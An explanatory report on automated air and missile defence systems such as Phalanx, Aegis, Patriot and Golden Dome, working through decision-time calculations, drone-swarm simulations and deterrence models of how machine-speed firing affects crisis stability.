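# Automated defence against drone swarms and missiles, and the effect of machine-speed decisions on crisis stability

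## How an automated air defence decides to fire, and where people come in

Automated air defence uses radars, computers and weapons to find, follow and shoot down incoming missiles, rockets, aircraft or drones with little human action on each shot. Armed forces have built such systems since the Second World War, as attacking aircraft and missiles grew faster and arrived in larger numbers. Computers now do much of the work that gun crews and plotting rooms once did, and in some settings they also fire. Beyond individual shots, critics fear that decisions made at machine speed could push two hostile states into a war, or a wider war, that neither had chosen. The seriousness of that risk depends on which decisions the machines make and which are left to people.

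### One ship, one missile

An American amphibious assault ship relies on the Ship Self-Defense System, software that connects its radars, guns, missiles and decoys. If an anti-ship missile approaches low over the waves at just under the speed of sound, the time between first detecting it and engaging it is less than a minute, according to a U.S. Navy training manual from 2000.

The horizon hides a sea-skimming missile until it is close, so the ship carries a radar that sweeps the horizon with a narrow beam once every two seconds. The crew chooses a sector and how far out the radar looks, and within that sector the radar automatically reports anything that leaves less than 30 seconds to react. If the missile's own radar is on, another sensor picks up the signal, compares it with a stored library and gives a bearing.

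A single radar return gives little more than a position. To build a track, the computer repeatedly measures the object's range, bearing and height, calculates its course and speed, and predicts where it will be when a shell or an interceptor could reach it. Operators can follow a target by hand on some consoles, but this is rarely practical when only seconds remain.

Identification is harder, because the machine has little besides movement to go on. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the tests programmed into the Phalanx, the ship's last-ditch gun. The system checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a lower and an upper limit, which the crew can adjust. None of these tests establishes what the object is.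 Larger systems add a radio query, called identification friend or foe. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves very little, because a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder doesn't reply either. Crews therefore load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft in advance, and the computer uses them to mark out zones where it is safe to shoot. Crew members can add information that radar can't supply, such as that a patrol is due back about now.

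If several missiles arrive together, the computer ranks them by preset rules. A close-in gun normally engages the most imminent threat first. The software then assigns each threat a short-range missile, the gun, jamming, or a cloud of radar-reflecting chaff. Officers mostly shape these two steps beforehand by entering rules that navies call "doctrine". The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for combat-system documents, describes this manual entry as the way to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

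The system's setting matters most when it is time to fire. As a decision aid, the Ship Self-Defense System displays "recommend engage" and waits. In automatic mode, which lets a defensive system select and engage targets without approval for each shot, it fires the weapons or launches the decoys itself. The radar keeps tracking afterwards. Phalanx itself checks whether it has destroyed the target, and an operator can stop the engagement with a manual override.

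### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a human on the loop, the machine fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon in real time once someone has activated it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first two roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" categories. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop.

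These labels describe who may act, but not how much anyone can do in the time available. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, argues that approval can in practice become a veto with a time limit, where the machine proposes a target and the operator has a few seconds to find a reason to refuse. The operator may also lean towards accepting because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is a known problem in air defence.

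*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report by Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, distinguishes three roles for people. The essential operator is needed for the weapon to work, the moral agent judges whether force is right in the particular case, and the fail-safe stops the weapon when something goes wrong. Machines have largely taken over the operator's role in air defence, but Scharre thinks the other two are much harder to automate. Requiring a person to approve each shot also keeps one error from being repeated, because every engagement waits for a new decision. When a person is "on the loop", supervising a system that can fire without approval, that protection depends on how fast the supervisor notices the fault.

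Human control also depends on the connection to the weapon. A crew aboard ship can physically switch off a malfunctioning gun, but someone supervising a distant weapon by radio can lose the link. The weapon then either stops or keeps operating unsupervised, depending on how it was designed. SIPRI notes that Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles from rockets, reportedly shuts down if the link is lost while it is mounted on an unmanned vehicle.

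### Four systems and their settings

The first automatic air defence system that SIPRI identifies, the American Mark 56, dates from the Second World War. By 2017 SIPRI had counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences of some kind. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give a lower figure of at least 30 countries because they count only defences that can fire without approval in a supervised mode. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), complains with some justification that the political debate has often treated such autonomy as something in the future.

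Phalanx first went to sea in 1980, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). The system carries its own radar and can run the whole sequence alone, from searching for targets to checking the damage. In manual mode it stops at "recommend fire" and an operator fires. On land, American bases have used a related system, C-RAM, against rockets and mortar rounds. Its computer draws no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person still confirms every target and fires. The two systems differ mostly because stray rounds and wrong targets are a bigger danger over an airbase than over open water.

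Aegis defends a whole group of ships. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan said in the *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an event series of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the U.S. Navy developed it because it knew its older weapons could not cope with many anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once. Aegis entered service in 1983. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Operators normally select the weapon, and the computer works out the timing and intercept point (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). SIPRI reports that crews reserve the full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

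Patriot, the US Army's system against aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, which needs an operator's authorisation to fire, and an automatic mode, which fires unless an operator intervenes. In either mode, the crew can abort an interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic logic was adapted from Safeguard. That system, from the early 1970s, was meant to fight a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, and the Army at first told crews to leave the automatic mode off. That changed when Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complex for a person to manage step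 by step.

Accounts differ on how easily a crew can take back control. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that both Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control. The systems can be switched over quickly, but Hawley argues that crews are poorly placed to use that control, because automatic mode offers few points at which to influence an engagement and people are bad at watching for hours and then judging in seconds. His evidence on Patriot is stronger than Work's and includes the two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

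Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and uses that to assess whether it is worth an interceptor. Like Patriot, it can run with a person in or on the loop, depending on how close and how serious the threat is. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control*, said that people using such systems only accept or override the computer's plan, and do so "in a matter of seconds". Yet in 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within acceptable human control, partly because they target munitions and not people.

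The choice of mode usually depends on how much time is available. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, simulated an air defence under growing pressure. Humans made the decisions in the low-stress case, and the system was fully automated in the high-stress case.

### Machine learning and swarms

In older systems, engineers wrote the rules, such as speed limits and target libraries. With a target library, the computer compares a signature with a list of approved targets and does not attack if it finds no match. With machine learning, a program derives its own criteria from large numbers of examples. The sequence of steps stays the same, and the gain comes mainly in detection and identification. Watermolen reports that machine learning now helps Aegis filter radar noise, which matters for cheap drones that are unpredictable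 and hard to target. Under the older rules, a gun set to ignore slow objects will also ignore a slow drone until someone lowers the speed limit.

The US Army wants to go further, with software that tells real threats from other objects, confirms what they are and picks the interceptor itself. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of its missile defence command, described this aim in August 2025 in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. Work expects better recognition to prevent some mistaken engagements, meaning fire on a friendly or civilian aircraft or another wrong target, but he also warns that current AI is brittle when circumstances change. Hawley also calls Patriot's hand-written rules brittle. With a fixed speed limit, though, investigators can at least see afterwards why a target passed the test, which is harder with a learned classifier.

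Drones are the main reason for the hurry, and the word "swarm" covers two problems. Strictly, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another during an attack, while a mass is many drones launched together that each fly their own route. Either can produce a saturation attack, one with more weapons than the defence can handle in the time available. By the Navy's figures, Phalanx holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, so it can fire continuously for about 20 seconds before someone has to reload it. A mass wears a defence down by numbers. Drones in a true swarm could also share what they detect and, as Work describes for future weapons, make up for the ones they lose. The defender's ranking of threats then goes out of date during the attack, which strengthens the case for letting a machine redo it.

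### Shooting down a weapon and answering an attack

So far this report has discussed interception, which means destroying a weapon already on its way. Retaliation, which means attacking whoever sent it, is a separate decision. The engagement window is the time between detecting an incoming weapon and the last moment the defence can intercept it. The decision window is the time leaders have after a warning to decide on retaliation or other wider action. A ship under missile attack must shoot within the minute, while its government can usually wait until morning to decide how to respond. Nuclear forces are the difficult exception, since leaders may fear losing their weapons before they can use them.

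Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* makes a similar distinction. It proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal strike on people or vehicles, but exempts defences against incoming munitions. If interception stayed fully separate from retaliation, automating interception might even calm a crisis, because a government whose ships survive has less reason to retaliate.

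A mistaken engagement can kill people and give their government a reason to respond. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly, but the crew misidentified it.

The sensors that track a projectile towards its target can also locate its launcher, and SIPRI notes that Trophy calculates the shooter's location. Firing at that location goes beyond interception. A defender may also fire before anything has been launched. In the Navy manual's training scenario, an officer detects an attack aircraft whose radar has stopped searching and locked on to a single target. He concludes that a launch is imminent and shoots the aircraft down. This may be sound naval practice, but it is also the first shot between two states, and it kills a pilot.

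Warnings also go up the chain of command. In the same scenario, the officer's report leads the air-defence commander to put every ship in the group on "Air Warning Red", which means an attack is in progress. A false alarm could be passed up the same way. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's computers wrongly showed five American missiles. He was under orders to report them, but he reported a malfunction instead. He had no interceptor to fire, so his warning system mattered only because it informed a decision about retaliation.

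Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems escalate against each other faster than people can intervene. The nearest comparison is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped drive American share prices down by nearly 10 percent within minutes. CNAS adds that regulators can halt stock trading, but nobody can call "time out" in a war. Fast defences alone would not produce a flash war, because two fleets that automatically shoot down each other's missiles are not escalating. A machine would also have to attack something new, or a person would have to act on a machine's report too quickly to check it.

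The evidence on how likely that is comes from calculations of flight times, theories of deterrence and arms races, automated financial markets, accident investigations, the missile and drone wars since 2024, false nuclear alarms, experiments, war games, and published government rules, budgets and agreements.

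## Calculating the time that an attack leaves for a decision

How long a defender has depends first on how far away the weapon is when a sensor picks it up. For anything flying low over the sea, the curve of the Earth sets the limit. A ship's radar can first see a missile at a distance of roughly

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The formula describes a straight line that just touches a sphere. Pure geometry would give 3.57 instead of 4.12. The larger figure allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards and lets them reach a little past the visible horizon.

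### A missile coming over the horizon

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water at a distance of up to about 28 km. A cruise missile travelling at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds. One travelling at 850 metres per second, two and a half times the speed of sound, takes about 30 seconds.

A person has only part of that time to decide. Suppose the ship takes ten seconds to build a track and assign a weapon, its interceptors average 700 metres per second, and they cannot hit anything closer than 2 km. The slower missile reaches the 2 km mark about 85 seconds after it appears, and an interceptor needs about three seconds to get there. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time and the ten seconds of tracking and assignment leaves about 73 seconds for a decision. The same calculation leaves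 about 17 seconds for the faster missile.

A crew that used all of that time would have only one shot. To leave time for a second, including five seconds to see whether the first one worked, it has to fire the first interceptor much sooner. A person still has about a minute to decide against the slower missile, but no time against the faster one. Requiring human approval against the faster missile therefore means giving up the second shot.

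These are best cases, because they assume that the radar detects the missile the moment it clears the horizon, and waves can hide it for longer. The distance to the radar's horizon grows only with the square root of the radar's height, so doubling that height to 40 metres gains about 25 seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one. An aircraft's radar at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile about 235 km away, which gives 13 minutes of warning at the lower speed and more than four and a half at the higher. To use that time for shooting, the ship also needs an interceptor that doesn't rely on the ship's own radar for guidance.

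### Forty drones and one reviewer

Drones are slower than missiles, but a person has to divide the available time among them. If the engagement window lasts T seconds and each of c reviewers needs s seconds per target, they can review cT/s targets. For example, one reviewer who needs 10 seconds per target can review ten drones in a 100-second window. If forty drones are coming and each shot needs approval, the defenders cannot fire at the other thirty.

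Four reviewers could cover all forty drones, provided they divide the sky into separate sectors and never examine the same drone twice. Drones that coordinate and cross between sectors would make that harder.

A single reviewer could also work faster, but reviewing all forty drones would leave only 2.5 seconds for each. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research on drivers taking back control from automated cars, which found that people gain almost no awareness of a situation in under three seconds and keep improving up to about seven. In the time available, one person could review 14 drones at seven seconds each, or 33 at three seconds each. Driving is only a rough guide to air defence, but if the figures are anywhere near right, one person cannot keep up with forty drones and also understand what they are approving.

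Approving fire on drones in batches looks more promising. If one person approves groups of four and still takes ten seconds per group, they can decide on all forty. However, a friendly aircraft mistakenly included in a group would be shot down with the drones. That risk may be acceptable when everything is approaching over empty sea from a hostile coast, but much less so near an airport.

Earlier detection lengthens T. For drones flying at 50 metres per second, a window of 100 seconds requires detecting them 5 km away, and covering all forty with one reviewer would require detecting them 20 km away. The horizon rarely prevents this, since a drone at an altitude of 50 metres is above a ship's horizon from more than 45 km away. Small drones are hard to detect mainly because they reflect little radar energy and move slowly.

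In automatic mode, s no longer applies and the weapons set the limit. If the ship has one gun and the gun needs five seconds per drone, it can engage twenty in 100 seconds. Switching from individual approval to automatic mode therefore raises the number of drones engaged from ten to twenty, and the other twenty get past the gun in either mode. If the gun needed ten seconds per drone, automation would gain nothing. People who argue for removing the human reviewer often assume that approval is the bottleneck without doing this calculation.

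The formula also overstates what the reviewer can do, because it assumes that all the drones are in view from the start, that they share one deadline, and that the person works through the whole window without pausing or checking anything twice.

### Simulated attacks on a destroyer

In *UAV Swarm Attack*, Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues (2012) at the US Naval Postgraduate School quantified a similar problem. In their scenario, eight drones attack a destroyer from all sides as it heads for port. Four home in on radar signals, and people steer the other four by radio. *U.S. Navy Plans to Fly First Drone Swarm This Summer* (2016) places these operators on a nearby fishing vessel. The ship defends itself with two Phalanx guns and six smaller guns. The team left out the ship's missiles and 5-inch gun because they judged that the drones would already be too close for these weapons and that firing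 them would endanger nearby civilians.

The drones fly at 69 metres per second. The ship has a 40 percent chance of detecting each drone at 1,000 metres, and further chances of 50 percent at 500 metres and 60 percent at 250. Each burst from a Phalanx has a 20 or 30 percent chance of destroying its target, depending on range, and a drone that gets through has a 90 percent chance of hitting the ship. Over 500 runs, an average of 3.82 of the eight drones (48 percent) hit the ship. With ten drones, the average was 5.4 hits.

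This happened in a model that includes time for the guns to find a target, fire, check the result and move on, but no time for human approval. A drone covers the last kilometre in about 14 seconds, so a person who took ten seconds per review would approve firing at only one of the eight drones before impact.

Extra Phalanx mounts helped a great deal, cutting the average to 2.50 hits. Jamming the radio-controlled drones as well reduced it to 1.56, and adding decoys for the radar-seeking ones reduced it to 1.12. Better sensors made little difference at first. But when the team drastically improved the guns, hits by ten drones levelled off at about 1.3, because some drones reached the ship before anyone had seen them. By the study's probabilities, the ship never detects 12 percent of the drones, so neither people nor machines can approve a shot at them.

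The study is better evidence for the general point than for the number 3.82. The team assumed many values to keep the work unclassified, and the study gives the Phalanx's firing cycle as 1.25 seconds in one place and 0.5 in another. The most important assumption is that the ship detects nothing beyond a kilometre. If it could detect the drones at 5 km, it would have 72 seconds and could use more of its weapons.

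In a later study at the same school, Jones and colleagues did vary how much of the decision-making was left to people. They divided an engagement into 17 steps, from collecting sensor data to authorising another shot, and rated how risky it would be to automate each. Against a missile arriving in 9.7 minutes, a defence that left the riskier steps largely to people failed in all 1,000 runs. The defence succeeded after the team raised the level of automation in six steps, including all five they had rated as moderate or high risk. Two of those five were choosing the attack option and checking how close friendly forces were.

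Much of this apparently strong evidence against human control comes from how the team set up the model. The team assumed that an unaided crew could just cope with an attack lasting about 59 minutes, then divided that time by 17 decisions to get nearly three and a half minutes for each. Nobody measured how long people take over these steps. A crew working at that pace is bound to fail against a missile that arrives in under ten minutes. The simulation also covers one missile at a time and assumes that every detection and every shot succeeds.

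### Ballistic missiles

A long-range ballistic missile is far faster than a cruise missile but gives much more warning because it comes from so far away. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025), an intercontinental missile would take about 40 minutes to fly the 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and spends less than a minute falling through the atmosphere.

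A submarine can fire from much closer. Ignoring the boost phase, a warhead takes about 12 minutes to travel 2,000 km on the path that needs the least energy, and a flatter path would be quicker. The short flight time makes a submarine well suited to a surprise attack on a capital. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* reports that the first phase of Golden Dome, the US missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025, focuses on deterring a strike aimed at killing American leaders, as well as a limited attack by a rogue nation.

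During the long coasting phase, a person has time to approve an interception. Intercepting a missile in its boost phase has advantages, because the burning engine is easy to see and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys, but the defence has to reach it within minutes. The American Physical Society estimates that sensors could confidently detect a liquid-fuelled missile such as North Korea's Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch, and that the defence would need another 20 seconds to work out where to aim. For the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, the figures are 30 and 15 seconds. An interceptor in orbit would then have to hit the Hwasong-15 by about 285 seconds after launch and the Hwasong-18 by about 165. If it leaves as soon as the defence knows where to aim, it has 220 seconds to reach the Hwasong-15 and 120 to reach the Hwasong-18.

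### Why interceptors in orbit leave no time for approval

Space-based interceptors are satellites that would ram a missile while its engines are still burning. They circle the Earth continuously, so at any moment most of them are too far away to help. Each one covers a circle whose radius depends on how long it can fly before the missile burns out. If someone spends 30 seconds deciding, the circle shrinks, and because its area depends on the square of the radius, the number of satellites rises faster than the time lost. Against the Hwasong-18, those 30 seconds take a quarter of the interceptor's flying time and more than double the number needed. The American Physical Society gives these minimum numbers:

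| Missiles launched close together | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if every interceptor works and the system leaves Alaska and the northern parts of the mainland undefended. The society concedes that better sensors and machine learning might free up some time, but nobody has yet worked out how much.

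"Decision time" here covers whatever a defender does after first estimating the missile's path, such as checking whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other rocket or a trick. Without this time, the system fires "almost automatically", in the society's words. A designer can give a person time to decide, but doing so against a salvo of ten solid-fuelled missiles requires 20,000 more interceptors.

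Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, reach a similar result with a different model. Their "release time" is the whole delay between the launch of the missile and the launch of the interceptor, and they test values of 15, 30 and 45 seconds. Increasing it from 15 to 45 seconds can roughly double the number of satellites needed. A 15-second release time would need a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated command system, and it would leave "functionally no decision time".

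In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the United States would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost at once (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) puts the cost of that constellation at $720 billion over two decades. The CBO did not publish the release time it assumed, but Stein and colleagues infer from their own model that it was about 15 seconds. If they are right, $720 billion would buy a system that fires almost automatically, and a system that left time for human approval would cost more.

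The United States may never build a space-based interceptor system. Twelve companies are developing prototypes, according to MeriTalk, but General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress in 2026 that the interceptors would not go into production unless they proved affordable on a large scale.

### Does a hypersonic missile leave 90 seconds?

Emil Michael, the US under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has used a shorter time to argue for autonomy. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that, in a 2026 podcast about the Pentagon's dispute with the company, he imagined the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. The figure means little without a starting point, which could be launch, first detection or the moment a particular radar picks up the missile.

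Jones and colleagues happen to get almost the same number. They assume that the Chinese DF-17, a missile that carries a hypersonic glider, flies at 3.4 km per second, about ten times the speed of sound. An Aegis ship whose radar detects it at 310 km has about 90 seconds before it arrives. The missile's full flight of 2,500 km takes just over 12 minutes, so earlier detection would leave more time. A radar that detects it at 1,000 km, like the one they list for the American THAAD missile defence system, would give the defender nearly five minutes. Satellites that detect the heat of the launch could warn the ship earlier still, but not precisely enough to aim an interceptor. These figures assume a straight path at constant speed, and a glider that manoeuvres would be harder to track.

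So 90 seconds is a fair estimate for one ship relying on its own radar, but a poor one for an attack on the American mainland, which Golden Dome is meant to defend. A missile with a range of 2,500 km cannot reach the mainland from China. Michael may have been thinking of the boost phase, since he was talking about interception in space. An interceptor has only about two minutes to catch a solid-fuelled missile in that phase, and its flight takes all of that time, leaving none for a decision.

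Michael also argued, according to SecurityWeek, that autonomous firing would carry little risk in this case, because it would take place in space and target only a weapon that was already attacking. Firing in space does avoid the danger to airliners, but the system must first establish that the object is an attacking missile, and a nearly automatic system has no time for that check. Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second system might fire at a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. An opponent could exploit this by regularly launching cheap rockets that look like missiles until the defender had used up its interceptors. The American Physical Society adds that a defence against North Korea would often have to fire over Chinese territory, and that interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia. Its conclusion that the consequences of firing by mistake "could be very serious"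 seems sounder than Michael's.

### The time left for retaliation

These calculations all concern the engagement window. They show fairly clearly that human approval of each shot stops working against fast sea-skimming missiles if the crew wants time for a second shot, against dozens of drones detected late, and against missiles in their boost phase. The decision window for retaliation is usually much longer.

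Even with nuclear missiles, a defence has much less time to fire than leaders have to decide whether to launch their own missiles. A boost-phase defence would have to fire about a minute after launch, but a warhead that got through would take more than half an hour to land. Leaders who plan to launch on warning, meaning to fire their own nuclear missiles on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed, have to decide within that half hour, or within about 12 minutes if the attack comes from a submarine nearby. Automating the decision to intercept would not shorten the time they have.

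A successful interception could lengthen the decision window. If the defence destroys the only missile in the air, leaders can take time to find out whether the launch was an attack or an accident. This works only if the attack is small and the leaders trust the defence. In a large attack, destroying a few missiles would do little to reduce the pressure to decide quickly. The American Physical Society rates the ability of current US systems to stop intercontinental missiles as low and expects it to stay low for 15 years, so a president would be rash to rely on them and wait.

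Firing by mistake could also leave another country less time to decide. If an American system fired a dozen interceptors over China at what turned out to be a satellite launch, Chinese leaders would have to work out within minutes what was coming towards them.

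## Theories of why speed rewards striking first and drives arms races

When leaders have just minutes to judge a warning, war becomes more likely only if waiting looks more dangerous to them than attacking. Strategists have mostly relied on a few simple models, the oldest from the early Cold War, to work out when that is the case. The models' creators weren't thinking of AI, but each model includes a factor that speed affects.

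### The fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, turned this fear into a formula. Let D1 be what it costs a state to strike first, including the retaliation it suffers, and D2 what it costs to be struck first, with peace counted as zero. If its leaders expect an attack with probability q, waiting costs them q × D2 on average, while striking costs D1. Striking looks better when

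q > D1/D2

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If D1 is 60 and D2 is 100, the state strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely. If D1 falls to 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The leaders still prefer peace to any war, but they would now start one on much weaker evidence of an attack.

Fast weapons can reduce the damage a side suffers if it strikes first (D1), because they can destroy the enemy's forces before the enemy uses them. For the same reason, they can increase the damage a side suffers if it waits and is struck first (D2). Speed also leaves less time to find out how likely the enemy is to attack (q).

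Suppose leaders in a crisis think there is a 1 percent chance that their rival is about to attack. Their sensors detect 99 percent of real attacks but also give a false alarm 2 percent of the time when there is no attack. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is one in three. Leaders who would strike only if that chance were above 60 percent would wait, but leaders with a threshold of 20 percent would strike, and two times out of three their rival would not have been attacking. If they had time to consult a second, independent sensor of the same quality and it showed no attack, the probability would fall to about half a percent, and both groups would wait. A few extra minutes therefore matter a great deal to a state with a low threshold, provided it uses them to check.

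Ellsberg proposed raising the threshold. Missile submarines and hardened silos survive a surprise attack, so an attacker has to expect heavy retaliation, which raises its D1. As D1 approaches D2, the threshold approaches 100 percent, and a state would wait even if it were certain an attack was coming.

More weapons do not always have this effect. Ellsberg considered a plan to put fixed, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to the damage it would suffer in retaliation. But they would have made an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union, which would have lowered its threshold for striking first. A large force of attack drones parked in the open near a border would have the same fault.

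The formula leaves out negotiation, limited attacks and every other option besides striking or waiting. Ellsberg admitted that it was at most "a machine for asking useful questions". Nobody can measure D1 or D2 with any confidence.

### False alarms on both sides

Schelling asked whether two frightened sides would make each other more afraid, and found that calm, calculating players would not. In his model, he gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also had some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident, and both sides knew that chance.

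If the chance is 20 percent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait, even though each knows the other is also afraid. If the chance is 80 percent on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The danger stays at its starting level until the chance on each side passes a threshold, here 50 percent, and then war is certain.

Schelling did find a spiral once he added an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for a plane. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees this and adjusts its own system in the same direction, so both are in more danger even though each acted sensibly.

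Whether the risks stop rising depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose one state's risk of attacking by mistake rises by one percentage point, and each side responds to any rise in the other's risk with a rise half as large in its own. The risks stop rising when the first state's is up by about 1.3 points and the second's by about 0.7. If each side responded to a one-point rise with a rise of more than one point, the risks would keep rising.

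This part of Schelling's theory comes closest to automated defence, where the crucial criteria are software settings, such as how slow an object must be before the system ignores it. But in his model a false alarm sets off an attack on the enemy, while in most automated defences it launches an interceptor. The spiral applies to these defences only if they shoot at something that belongs to the rival, such as a patrol aircraft, or if their warnings feed into a decision to retaliate.

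Schelling compared the two sides to armed watchmen patrolling the same building, who would be safer if both agreed to be slower to shoot. But neither can verify the agreement. An inspector can count radars, but the risk depends on how long a commander will wait to be sure an attack is real. Schelling therefore suggested improving the equipment, even if the richer side had to pay for its rival's better warning system. Software makes verification harder, because a government could change the firing criteria in every battery overnight without moving any launchers.

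### How a first-strike advantage shrinks the room for a deal

War harms both sides, so there should usually be some way to divide what they are disputing that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to agree on one. As part of his answer, he describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust the other's promise of peace.

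Fearon sets the value of everything in dispute at 1 and uses four quantities:

- p_f is the probability that state A wins if it attacks first.
- p_s is the probability that A wins if B attacks first.
- c_A is the cost of war to A, measured against the value of what is in dispute.
- c_B is the cost of war to B, measured the same way.

By attacking first, A can expect p_f − c_A, so it will not accept a smaller share than that. B wins with probability 1 − p_s if it attacks first, so it will not accept less than 1 − p_s − c_B. A peaceful division can satisfy both only if

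p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

In words, the advantage of going first must not exceed the combined cost of the war.

Suppose A wins 60 percent of the time if it attacks first and 40 percent if it attacks second, and war costs each side 0.15. The advantage of striking first is 0.2, less than the combined cost of 0.3, so the condition holds. Each side needs at least 0.45, so any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will keep the peace. Now suppose that faster weapons raise A's chance to 80 percent if it attacks first and cut it to 20 percent if it attacks second. The advantage is 0.6, twice the combined cost. Each side now needs at least 0.65, and no division can give both that much.

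Fearon doubts that the second case has ever caused a war. In July 1914, European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage is harmful because it makes other problems worse. In the example above, if neither side gained by striking first and each had an even chance of winning, A's share could lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. In the first case, the range is only a third as wide, so a smaller misjudgement of what the rival will accept can start a war.

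Misjudgements are also hard to correct. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia about the Japanese army and its plan of attack, but it could not reveal the plan without losing the advantage it expected to gain. A government with good defensive software is in a similar position, because a convincing demonstration of it might show a rival how to defeat it.

Faster weapons don't necessarily favour the attacker in Fearon's sense. He points out that a new technology may instead make outcomes more extreme, so that total victory and total defeat both become more likely. A state that cares most about survival would then have more reason to avoid war. The claim that speed rewards striking first therefore requires evidence that speed changes who wins, and a higher pace of fighting isn't enough to show that.

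Powell (2006) connects first strikes with arms races by arguing that the same mechanism causes pre-emptive wars, which a state starts because it expects an attack, and preventive wars, which it starts because it expects to grow weaker. In both, power can shift so far and so fast that a bargain made today will not hold tomorrow. If a government believes that its rival will soon have much faster forces, it may prefer to fight before the rival gets them. Fearon thinks that such preventive motives have caused war more often than pre-emptive ones.

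### One salvo between two fleets

These models take the advantage of striking first as given. A model of naval combat shows where it can come from. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives the number of ships that fleet B loses to one salvo from fleet A as

losses to B = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

A and B are the numbers of ships on each side. Each ship in A fires α well-aimed missiles, each ship in B can shoot down b₃ of them, and b₁ is the number of hits that puts one ship out of action. The losses can't be less than zero or more than the whole fleet.

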